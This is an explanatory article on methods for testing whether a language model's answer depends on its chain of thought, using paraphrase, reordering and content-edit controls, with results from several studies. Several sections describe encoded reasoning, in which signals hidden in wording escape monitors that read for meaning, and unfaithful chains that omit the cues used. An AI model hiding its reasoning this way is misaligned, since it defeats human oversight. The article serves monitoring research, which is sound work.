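# Paraphrasing and reordering reasoning steps to test what a model uses in its chain of thought

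## What rewording and reordering are meant to test

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer, such as the lines of a sum, a comparison of multiple-choice options or a plan for a software agent's next action. Many people read this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether the answer depends on the text at all, and on which of its features. In a paraphrase test, they reword a chain that a model has written, give it back to the model and see whether the answer changes. In a reordering test, they keep the sentences the same and change their order. The paraphrase test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

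### How a model comes to depend on its own text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, given all the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. So the chain is output while the model writes it and input from then on. Write q for the question, r₁ to rₙ for the steps of the chain r, and a for the answer. The probability that the model writes this chain and then this answer is

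P(r, a | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) × P(a | q, r)

The tests concern the last factor, the probability of the answer a given the question q and the finished chain r. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) write the altered chain as r̃ = T(r), where T is the experimenter's change to the text, and ask how close P(a | q, r̃) stays to P(a | q, r).

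That last factor doesn't require the model to have written r itself. The experimenter puts the altered chain where the model's own reasoning would be and lets the model generate from there, which is called prefilling. The model computes its internal state afresh from the text it receives, so only what the experimenter kept of the original chain remains. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models do not support prefilling, and they ran their study on four open models.

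That study bears on the worry that a model might recognise an altered chain as tampered text and change its behaviour for that reason. Napa and colleagues altered half of the chains, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked them to say which chains were altered. Accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the whole second half of a chain. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. When told that one step was a paraphrase and asked which, the models found it in only a few per cent of cases. Napa and colleagues suspect that the proprietary models they could not test would do better, so the result is reassuring mainly for open models of early 2026.

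The structure of current models gives reason to expect that the chain matters at least sometimes. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top. A result computed in a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps, each building on the last, must use the chain as working memory. They add that a human reader may still not be able to understand what the model stores there.

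What counts as "sufficiently long" keeps changing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Many questions in this literature are far easier, so a model can reach the answer either through the chain or directly from the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the direct route as a shortcut. Because a model may take that shortcut, the chain's position before the answer doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

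### Content, wording and order

The example throughout is a shopping problem. Three pens at £2 each are half price, and four pads at £5 each are 10% off. What is the total? Suppose a model writes the chain in the second column below. The other columns show a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the content and the order of steps; a reordering, which keeps the sentences but changes their order; and a content edit, which changes what the chain states.

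| Position | Original | Paraphrase | Reordering | Content edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost £6. | The price of the pens is £6. | The pads cost £20. | The pens cost £6. |
| 2 | The pads cost £20. | For the pads one pays £20. | The discounted pads cost £18. | The pads cost £20. |
| 3 | The discounted pens cost £3. | After the reduction, the pens are £3. | The pens cost £6. | The discounted pens cost £3. |
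| 4 | The discounted pads cost £18. | After the reduction, the pads are £18. | The discounted pens cost £3. | The discounted pads cost £16. |
| 5 | The total is £21. | (left to the model) | (left to the model) | (left to the model) |

The altered versions stop before step 5 because that step states the answer, "£21", which a model can copy. The original has to stop there too for the comparison to be fair.

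Content is what a competent reader would take from the chain, such as the fact that the discounted pads cost £18. If the model adds £3 and £18 to get its total, its answer depends on that content.

A model's answer could also depend on the wording of its chain of thought. For example, a model could write "cost" when the total is odd and "come to" when it is even, then use this signal later to choose its answer. A reader would see an ordinary sum and miss the signal. Researchers use the term "encoded reasoning" for information that sits in the wording or format of the chain and that a reader would not find in its meaning. The paraphrase in the table does not contain "cost", so it would remove the signal while keeping every price.

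Lanham and colleagues suggest that training might produce such a code in two ways. A model trained to be both correct and brief could encode more information in its phrasing, and a model that loses reward for certain content could learn to disguise that content. The second has some experimental support. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by McCarthy and colleagues in which penalising particular strings in the chain of thought led to encoded reasoning.

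Order needs more care, because it plays different roles when the model writes the chain and when it reads it. While writing, the model can use only the steps it has already written, so the price of the pens has to come before step 3 if the model is to use it to work out the discounted price. Researchers map such links between steps as a dependency graph. By the time the model gives its total, all four prices are in the text, and it could pick out £3 and £18 wherever they appear. The order may therefore matter when the model produces the chain but not when it answers from it. But a model could also simply give extra weight to whatever figure comes last. That figure is £18 in the original and £3 in the reordering, so the answer might well change.

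Reordering can also change a chain's meaning. *CRoS* (2026), which shuffles the lines of a chain and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes, says the procedure "approximately preserves" the content. The pens-and-pads chain largely keeps its meaning when reordered because every sentence names its subject. If step 3 had read "Half of that is £3", moving it would have changed what "that" refers to, and so accidentally changed the content.

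### What the controls are for

The content edit alone changes step 4 to give £16 for the discounted pads. If the model then answers £19, that is strong evidence that it used the £16, because the edited chain leads to exactly £19. Results are seldom this clear. A multiple-choice question may not offer £19, and Lanham and colleagues found that their model often picked the option closest to the answer its faulty chain implied. In other designs, the researcher records only that the original answer has become less probable.

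A drop like that has more than one possible cause. The edit changed what the chain states, but it also replaced the model's own text with someone else's. The new text may be a little less natural to the model, or cutting and inserting text may disturb the answer whatever the inserted words mean. A paraphrase brings the same kinds of disturbance but keeps the content the same, so it serves as a control, a comparison condition that differs only in the respect under study. If the content edit changes the answer and the paraphrase does not, the answer depended on the content.

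In an invented example, the model gives the answer £21 a probability of 0.96 after the original four steps, 0.94 after the paraphrase, 0.95 after the reordering and 0.15 after the content edit. The edit lowers that probability by 0.81 and the paraphrase lowers it by 0.02. We can attribute the difference of 0.79 to content if the paraphrase disturbs the text about as much as the edit does. Here the paraphrase disturbs the text more, since it rewrites four sentences while the edit changes one number, so the estimate is if anything cautious. The reordering moves the model's own sentences without rewording them, which shows how much of the drop could come from disrupting the layout of the chain alone.

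*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows this plan. It corrupts single steps at up to five positions in a chain, cuts off everything after the corrupted step, and uses generated paraphrases as controls. It applies no quality filter to the paraphrases, on the ground that they preserve meaning. This is the weak point of the design, because a paraphrase can change the content. If the rewriting model turned "£18" into "just under £20", the control would show an effect of the changed amount rather than of the wording.

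Other patterns of results are harder to interpret. If both the edit and the paraphrase change the answer, the model may depend on wording, the paraphrase may have lost some of the meaning, or any insertion may disrupt the model so much that the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. If only the paraphrase changes the answer, encoded reasoning is a serious possibility, but a careless paraphrase is the more likely explanation until someone has checked it.

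Sometimes none of the edits changes the answer. This doesn't show that the model ignored the chain, because a model that reads "£16" can still work out 10% off £20 for itself and answer £21. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar corrections in unedited chains. In one example, a model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 when it adds up the sides, without mentioning the change. The final answer did not use the wrong value, but it may still have depended on the rest of the chain.

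An experimenter testing wording also needs a content edit as a control, to show that the model was using the chain at all. Without it, an answer that stays the same after a paraphrase is little evidence about wording. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. A paraphrase that changes no answers on the science questions is almost uninformative, because the model would mostly have given the same answers with no chain. The same result on the algebra problems would be useful evidence.

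### What hangs on it for people who monitor models

People increasingly read chains of thought to supervise AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice for one AI agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. This review can catch a bad plan only if the text states the plan in a form the reviewer can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts it as a primary failure when a model reasons illegibly, in code, or without writing anything down.

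If a paraphrase that keeps the meaning changes what a model does, a monitor that reads for meaning is missing something that affects the model's behavior. If even a large edit to the content changes nothing, the model may be making its decisions outside the chain of thought, so a harmless-looking chain is a weak reason to trust the model. Sensitivity to the order of steps matters less to someone looking for bad intentions than to someone who reads the chain as a proof and wants to know which step led to which.

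*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) notes that Anthropic used a paraphrase-based check for encoded reasoning when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.6. The paper calls the assumption behind the check brittle, because the check would miss a code that survives rewording. Many researchers assume that the chain of thought is a real account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 made this assumption and built their method or safety argument on it.

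### Reliance and faithfulness

These tests measure reliance. An answer relies on a feature of the chain if changing that feature changes the answer or its probability. Faithfulness is a stronger property. Lanham and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, call a chain faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

An answer can rely on a chain of thought that is unfaithful. Suppose someone adds the note "The till says £19" to the shopping problem. The model writes a chain in which the discounted pads cost £16, adds £3 and answers £19. If we put £18 back in step 4, the answer may return to £21, which would show that it relies on the chain. The chain is still unfaithful, because the model wrote £16 only to reach the figure in the note, and the chain never mentions the note. A chain can also be truthful about the source of an answer that does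 not rely on it. This would happen if the model wrote "I am going by the till" and answered £19, but would have given that answer whatever the chain contained.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) put misleading cues into multiple-choice questions and tracked the probability of the final answer as the chain grew. In some small models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's chains, chains that never mentioned the cue often steered the model towards the cued answer. In QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the final answer's probability was high from the start and stayed roughly level, even when the chain openly acknowledged the cue. The study covers only two kinds of cue, but one counterexample in each direction is enough to show that neither influencing the answer nor acknowledging the cue guarantees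 the other.

Models often don't mention such cues when they use them. In a similar experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

Some researchers equate faithfulness with causal dependence, so that a chain counts as faithful if changing it changes the answer. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. The steps must be causally relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior factor, the chain must disclose everything causally important, and the reasoning should be sound. (They relax the last condition, since a model can reason badly and report it truthfully.) Content edits, used alongside paraphrases and reorderings, give good evidence of whether a step is relevant, partial evidence of dependence, and almost no evidence of completeness.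 For example, rewording and reordering the pens-and-pads chain would not reveal the note about the till, because the note is in the question and the chain never mentions it.

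## Choosing where to insert the altered text and how to read the effect

In the pens-and-pads example, the researcher replaced all four steps at once and had the model give its total immediately. A researcher could also replace only the opening steps and let the model continue, reword each step while the model is still working, or train a model on reworded chains. The same paraphrase may change the answer in one design but not another, because the designs differ in how much opportunity the model has to recover what the paraphrase removed.

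### Four designs

| Design | What the model receives | What a researcher can learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole altered chain, forced answer | The question, the complete altered chain and the opening words of an answer | Whether the answer depends on the changed feature once the chain is complete | The chain may already state the answer |
| Altered beginning, free continuation | The question and the first few steps, altered | Whether the change affects the reasoning that follows | The model can work out again whatever the change removed |
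| Rewriting during generation | Each of its own steps in other words, before it writes the next | Whether the model can reason when none of its wording survives | Rewriting errors build up |
| Training on altered chains | Altered chains as training examples | Whether a model can learn the task without the changed feature | Training changes the model under study |

For their main results, Chen and colleagues used a whole altered chain with a forced answer. They had each model write chains for a set of benchmark questions, then altered the chains and returned them to the same model, followed by the words "Thus, the answer is". For the shopping problem, the model would receive the four paraphrased steps and "The total is £", and the next number it wrote would be its answer.

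Such closing words do not always make a model answer immediately. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) removed steps from solutions to school mathematics problems and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps anyway. A researcher can prevent this by limiting the output to a few tokens, or by reading the probability of the answer at that position instead of sampling text.

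With an altered beginning, the model would receive "The price of the pens is £6. For the pads one pays £20." and work out the discounts and the total itself. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models this way, on 100 problems for each kind of change. An incorrect calculation in the opening steps lowered average accuracy from 96% to 78%. Most of the loss came from the smaller models. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. The opening steps came from the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so the models were continuing someone else's reasoning in both the clean and altered conditions.

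Rewriting each step during generation can reveal effects of wording that a paraphrase of the finished text misses. Suppose the model chooses between "cost" and "come to" in step 1, then uses that choice to decide which figure to write in step 4. Paraphrasing the finished chain removes the signal but keeps the figure, so the answer stays the same even though the wording helped to produce it. If the rewriter turns "The pens cost £6" into "The price of the pens is £6" before the model writes step 2, the signal is gone before the model can use it. However, the researcher no longer has a fixed original for comparison, because the model may take another route after the first rewritten step. If the rewriter gets a price wrong, the error also carries into everything that follows. The control has to interrupt the model at the same points and return its own text unchanged.

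Training on altered chains is the most indirect of the four designs. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models this way in *LIFT*, to make the models depend more on their steps rather than to test wording. They replaced one step with an irrelevant fact in a similar style, let the model continue, and trained it on the continuations that had made the original answer less probable. They then repeated the replacement test on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The average effect of replacing a step was 0.45 in their trained Qwen3-8B model and 0.09 in a comparison model trained on answers alone (the next part explains the scale). Training had therefore changed the reliance that a researcher would want to measure. For the same reason, a model that does well after training on paraphrases can learn to work without its old wording, but may still have relied on it before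 training.

### Three measures of the effect

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The same-answer rate is the share on which it gives its original answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gets seven of ten shopping problems right. After a paraphrase, two right answers become wrong, two wrong answers become right, and the other six stay the same. Accuracy is still 70%, but the same-answer rate is 60% because four answers changed. The same-answer rate is usually the better measure for questions about reliance. The two measures are equal if the researcher keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, as many studies do.

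Both measures need a rule for when two answers match. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed units partway through some solutions, for example from minutes to seconds, and accuracy fell by 9 points on average. They warn that many of the questions did not include a unit for the answer, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct in another unit.

The drop in log-probability is more sensitive, because it can register a change that is too small to alter the answer. With q, r and a as in the previous section, and r′ for the altered chain, the drop is

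d = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

With natural logarithms, the original answer is eᵈ times less probable after the altered chain, as Swaroop and colleagues explain. In the invented figures for the shopping problem, the content edit lowered the probability of £21 from 0.96 to 0.15, so d is 1.86, a factor of about 6.4. The paraphrase lowered it only to 0.94, so d is 0.02, a factor of 1.02. If another change lowered it to 0.60, d would be 0.47, but a model that always picks its most probable answer would still answer £21, so accuracy and the same-answer rate would stay the same.

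The logarithm exaggerates changes among improbable answers. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 gives d = 2.30, more than the content edit above, although the answer was already improbable. A few such cases can dominate an average. Swaroop and colleagues left scores above 8 out of their training data because chains with such scores were typically incoherent. A score of 8 means the answer has become about 3,000 times less probable. The measure also requires a fixed answer format, since "£21" and "21 pounds" are different strings with different probabilities. The researcher must also be able to read the model's probabilities.

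The value of d depends heavily on what happens to the steps after the altered one. Swaroop and colleagues calculated it in three ways for their comparison version of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The average drop was 0.58 when the model generated the rest of the chain again, and 0.43 when they kept the original later steps, because a later step that computes the answer can override an earlier change. When they deleted the step and everything after it, the drop was 3.47, eight times the smallest. Researchers can therefore compare drops only between tests that treat the later steps the same way.

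### When the chain already states the answer

Models often state their answer well before the end of the chain and then check it. Chen and colleagues show a chain for a problem about number bases in which the answer, 70, first appears around the middle and occurs seven times in all. A model that receives this chain back can and will copy the 70, however thoroughly the rest has been reworded or shuffled. This answer leakage makes a chain look robust to changes that the model could ignore. On the AIME 2025 problems described below, masking only the answer lowered one model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

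One remedy is to stop the chain just before the first sentence that states the answer, which is why the table of pens and pads ended at step 4. This removes any later checking and may leave the model little to do. In the problem about bases, the text just before the answer, 70, first appears gives the two valid bases as 21 and 49, so the model only has to add them and the test mostly concerns the last line or two.

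A researcher can also delete each sentence that states the answer, or mask the answer with a neutral symbol. Masking preserves the length and layout of the chain, but it works badly for short answers. If the answer is 7, masking may remove many unrelated sevens. The researcher needs to remove the answer the model reached, which is not always the correct one. In a multiple-choice question, this means removing both the letter and the text of the option.

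Leakage probably affects part of *Fragile Thoughts*. In one condition, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal added irrelevant remarks to solutions, and average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Their printed example keeps the whole solution, including the last line with the answer. Ministral 3B scored 99% on the clean texts in this condition but between 78% and 86% on the clean texts in the other four, as one would expect if it could copy the answer here. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of how well models filter out irrelevant material. Models do not always copy the answer, though. In another condition, the text gave the correct answer of 45 squats, followed by a false equation credited to the problem's author. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question and answered 60.

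### How free continuation lets a model start again

Suppose a paraphrase of the shopping chain leaves out every price. With a forced answer, the model has to produce a total from the incomplete chain. In free continuation, it can go back to the question, write "Three pens at £2 each cost £6" and recalculate the £21 total. The bad paraphrase would then look harmless because the answer didn't change.

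Chen and colleagues measured how large this problem can be on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never succeeds. Each model wrote ten chains per problem. The researchers then compared free continuation with a forced answer, once with the model's own intact chain and once with no chain.

| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Own chain, free | Own chain, forced | No chain, free | No chain, forced |
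|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00% | 78.00% | 28.33% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.00% | 88.67% | 46.33% | 0.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33% | 91.33% | 7.00% | 4.00% |

With an intact chain, the two readouts (letting the model keep writing and making it answer at once) agree almost perfectly, so a trial run on unedited chains would not reveal that they can differ. Without a chain, DeepSeek recovers more than half of its usual accuracy if it can keep writing, but none if it must answer at once. GPT-OSS recovers very little either way, so researchers cannot correct for new reasoning by subtracting a standard amount and have to measure its effect for each model.

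Chen and colleagues chose forced answers for this reason, and that is the right choice for testing what a model takes from a finished chain. Free continuation is closer to ordinary use, where a model can keep reasoning after an odd sentence. Someone who wants to know whether rewording would change an agent's behaviour should run both. If a paraphrase lowers accuracy with a forced answer but not in free continuation, the model lost something that it could replace by reasoning further. A long continuation is a clue that this happened, since a model that starts its reasoning again usually writes more than one that only finishes it.

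### Choosing a task that needs its chain

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how task difficulty affects what a model does with a false step. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The shopping problem, with £16 in place of £18 for the discounted pads, can illustrate the three responses they distinguished. The model bypasses the error if it goes on to £21 without comment, self-corrects if it writes "Wait, 10% off £20 is £18", and propagates the error if it answers £19. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, were as follows.

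| Task | Accuracy before any edit | Bypass | Self-correct | Propagate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often it followed the false step. However, the edits also differed by task, with changed numbers in GSM8K and false statements in words in the other two, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations. Changed numbers propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, while false statements propagated in 6.5% on GSM8K and 18.6% on the harder task. In their regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for only 0.8%, but on the harder arithmetic task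 the kind of edit made a difference of 46 points. A content edit used as a control should therefore change something the model has to calculate with.

The figures for bypass and self-correction are unreliable. A language model did most of the classification, and when Jia and Mu reworded its instructions, the share of bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. The propagation figures are more reliable because propagation requires a wrong final answer, and two human annotators agreed about it in all 500 cases they read. In a random part of that sample, they found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels, because the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. They found it in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases, so the tasks rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller than the table suggests.

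For a test of wording, GSM8K would be about as uninformative as the school science questions in the previous section, since Gemma reached the right answer about 96% of the time even after a plainly false step. Models can still need written reasoning to solve GSM8K. Swaroop and colleagues found that three other small models scored 50%, 90% and 90% on it with a chain, but 8%, 17% and 33% without one. Gemma may well need a chain too, because free continuation lets it write a new one after the false step. Bypass shows only that the answer did not depend on the altered step, so it does not support Jia and Mu's broader claim that the chain is "decorative" on easy tasks.

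Errors placed earlier in the chain propagated more often. Across all three tasks, 33.5% of errors propagated when placed a quarter of the way through, 27.4% when placed in the middle and 22.5% when placed three quarters of the way through. Propagation also depended on training. A small model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 propagated only 2.7% of errors on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Altering the beginning of a chain and letting the model continue freely may therefore be a rather insensitive test for reasoning models, the models whose chains people most want to test.

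A task that one model can solve only with a chain of thought may not require one for another model. In AISI's tests, the hardest problems that GPT-6 Astra solved without written working would take a strong student about 40 minutes each. The AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem (three hours for 15 problems). OLMo and DeepSeek scored zero on the AIME when they had to answer without a chain, but a model like GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve much of it that way. If so, AIME problems would be a poor choice for testing how much it relies on the wording of its chain.

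This is likely to get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full paper on the AISI tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link better reasoning without a chain to lower perplexity in the base model, which means that the model predicts ordinary text better after its first stage of training. Developers work to lower perplexity in every new generation, so a researcher cannot reuse an older model's published no-chain score for a newer one.

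### The baselines every test needs

The researcher first compares the altered chain with the unedited one, cut, inserted and sampled in the same way, because models that sample their output can give different answers to identical text. If the same-answer rate is 93% both after a paraphrase and after reinserting the original text, the paraphrase had no measurable effect. This baseline has to use the same questions as the altered condition.

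A run without any chain shows how much there was to lose. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OLMo scored 58% with its own chain and 36% with a forced answer and no chain. Even a change that destroyed the chain completely might cost only 22 points there, against 78 on AIME. To compare tasks, one can express the loss as a share of what the chain contributed:

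share lost = (accuracy with unedited chain − accuracy with altered chain) / (accuracy with unedited chain − accuracy with no chain)

A hypothetical loss of 11 points would be half of the chain's contribution on GPQA-Diamond but only a seventh on AIME. This share becomes unstable when the chain contributes little, and it is then better to choose another task. The outputs of the no-chain run are also worth reading. In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 40% without a chain on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, which is below chance. The scoring may have failed to parse some outputs, rather than the model lacking knowledge. If so, the chain would look more useful than it was.

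Replacing the chain with random text separates the effect of the chain's content from the effect of having any text there. Chen and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which transformers did well on demanding tasks with meaningless filler, because the extra tokens allowed more computation. Chen and colleagues filled the chain either with random tokens or with words drawn at random according to how often each occurred in the original. On AIME, both kinds left OLMo at 0%. On CodeElo, a set of programming problems, DeepSeek scored 0% with no chain and 21% with random words. On GPQA-Diamond, OLMo scored 36% with no chain and 22% with random words. Random text can therefore help or hurt relative to an empty space, so neither baseline can replace the other. Words drawn from the original chain can also leak the answer. A random draw from the chain about number bases would probably contain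 "70" several times, so the researcher has to remove the answer before drawing.

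## Producing a paraphrase and checking that its meaning survived

A study may need thousands of paraphrases, so researchers usually have a language model, the rewriter, produce them. Rewriters leave things out, round figures and settle questions the original left open. Each slip changes the content slightly, but a researcher can mistake it for a change of wording.

### What has to survive

| What must survive | Original | Damaged paraphrase |
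|---|---|---|
| A proposition | The pens are half price, but the pads are not. | The pens are half price. |
| A number, with its unit and subject | The discounted pads cost £18. | The discounted pads cost £18 each. |
| An inferential link | The pads are 10% off, so the £20 falls to £18. | The pads are 10% off. The price is £18. |
| The order of steps | The pens cost £6. At half price they cost £3. | The pens cost £3, which is half of £6. |
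| An expression of doubt | Wait, is the 10% off each pad or off the total? | The 10% is off the total. |

Lanham and colleagues print a paraphrase that loses two propositions (things the text states as true), despite the prompt's instruction to keep exactly the same information. The original chain concludes that being waves is the only similarity between light and sound, and that the correct answer is therefore choice (C). The paraphrase says that light and sound are similar in that both are waves, and adds that they differ in many fundamental ways. It omits the claim that this is their only similarity, and it omits the choice of answer.

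A paraphrase can keep a number but change what it means. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes experiments on reworded loan summaries in which annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenditures of $18,742. A model that compared the versions rated the meaning as preserved in about 97% of pairs after light rewriting and 84% after aggressive rewriting, so requiring more new wording can make changes in meaning more likely.

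Inferential links are words such as "so", "because" and "unless" that show how one statement depends on another. The damaged version in the table states nothing false, but it no longer shows that the £18 comes from the £20.

Doubt is the easiest of the five to lose, because a rewriter can drop a question or a "wait" and still keep every stated fact. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives an example. The original chain represents a two-digit number as 10a + b, raises the possibility of a simpler way, and ends with "Let me see." The paraphrase calls the number N and states that, for simplicity, the calculation will use N directly. This turns an open search for a method into a decision. The change was typical of the paper's paraphrases, in which sentences expressing doubt were less than half as common as in ordinary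 chains.

The word "wait" often marks the place where a model goes back to check a step, which a person monitoring the model would want to know about. It is therefore safer to treat expressions of doubt as content than as style. A researcher who treats them as style should say so before running the test, because this choice determines how to interpret a change in the answer.

### Instructing the rewriter

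Three studies illustrate how much the instructions can differ.

| | Lanham and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues | Napa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Apparently the tested model itself | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Text to reword | The first sentence, the first two, and so on | Every step up to one of five points in the chain | One step, or roughly the first half |
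| Main request | The same information in different wording | Every piece of information, in the same logical order, with no gaps | For one step, a clear and concise paraphrase |
| Problem shown to the rewriter | No | Yes | Yes |

A model that paraphrases its own chains understands their notation, but it may fall back into the same phrasing habits, and any signal in those habits could survive. A different model breaks the habits more reliably, but it may misread a chain that a stronger model wrote. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, then repeated the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash and got similar scores. The result is therefore less likely to be due to one rewriter's quirks, although two rewriters can damage a text in the same way.

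A researcher should record which rewriter produced each paraphrase, because software can switch between them. Their program switched to the other model if an access key failed, and if that failed too, it replaced words with synonyms. Synonym replacement is risky in mathematics because it can change the meaning of technical terms, for example by turning "odd number" into "strange number".

Small additions to a paraphrasing prompt can lead the rewriter to change the content. Asking for a concise paraphrase encourages it to shorten the text, and asking for no logical gaps encourages it to add steps that the original skipped. Liu and colleagues asked for about the same length, which at least makes large omissions easier to notice. A cautious prompt would ask the rewriter to keep every number, unit, name and negation, to keep questions as questions, and not to add, correct or omit anything.

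Rewording one step at a time makes checking easier, because each new step has exactly one counterpart in the original. But a rewriter given only "Half of that is £3" has no way to identify what "that" refers to. Rewording the whole chain at once supplies the missing context, but the rewriter can then merge, move or drop steps. Errors also accumulate, so if a rewriter damages one step in 200 at random, a 30-step chain has a 14% chance of containing at least one damaged step (1 − 0.995³⁰). A good compromise is to give the rewriter the preceding steps as context, ask for the current step only, and have a program insert the result into the chain.

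Napa and colleagues had the rewriter return the entire chain, including the part it was supposed to leave unchanged. For the half-chain version, a program then took the first 50% of that output. If the reworded half was shorter than the original half, the extract would end with some original text. This matters little for their question of whether models notice alterations, but it would make a measurement of reliance on wording less accurate.

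Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its words. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Von Recum and colleagues used 0, which makes the rewriting nearly repeatable but yields only one paraphrase per chain. If the answer changes, it is unclear whether any rewording would have changed it or only this one. Sampling several paraphrases at a higher temperature distinguishes the two cases, but it produces more paraphrases to check and probably more errors among them.

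The safest way to handle equations is to prevent the rewriter from changing them. A program replaces an equation such as "£20 × 0.9 = £18" with a placeholder, the rewriter rewords the sentence around it, and the program puts the equation back. This preserves the notation as well as the numbers, so if the model encodes a signal by choosing between "20 × 0.9" and "0.9 × 20", the paraphrase doesn't remove it. A null result therefore applies only to the prose.

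The paraphrase prompt in *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) requires every calculation and its result to appear between angle quotation marks, as in «20*0.9=18», which lets a program recompute each result. The tested model would not normally write these marks, so the unedited chain needs the same format for a fair comparison.

Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginnings of chains to avoid leaking the final answer. Von Recum and colleagues told the rewriter to stop before the final answer if the chain contained one. If the answer first appears early, the rewriter may stop there, leaving the paraphrase much shorter than the chain it replaces. It is better to have a program cut the chain before rewriting, so that the original and the paraphrase end at the same step.

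Lanham and colleagues hid the question from the rewriter so that it would not steer the reasoning toward the correct answer. A rewriter that can see the problem can also solve it, and may then repair the chain while rewording it. But hiding the question can also introduce errors. In the shopping problem, a step might mention "the second offer" without saying what it is, and a rewriter that hasn't seen the offers may guess wrong.

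Hiding the question also works less well than it used to. Reasoning models tend to begin by restating the problem, as in the chain about the two-digit number, so the rewriter often learns the question anyway. For these opening steps, showing or hiding the question probably makes little difference, and telling the rewriter not to correct anything matters more. When a chain is hard to follow alone, the researcher can give the rewriter the facts of the problem (the prices and discounts) without the question about the total.

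### Matching numbers and comparing embeddings

The easiest check is a program that lists the numbers in each version and compares the lists. It catches a changed price, such as £18 turned into £16, or a missing one. It misses every error that leaves the numbers the same, such as "£18 each", the switch from annual to monthly expenses, a lost "not", or two swapped prices.

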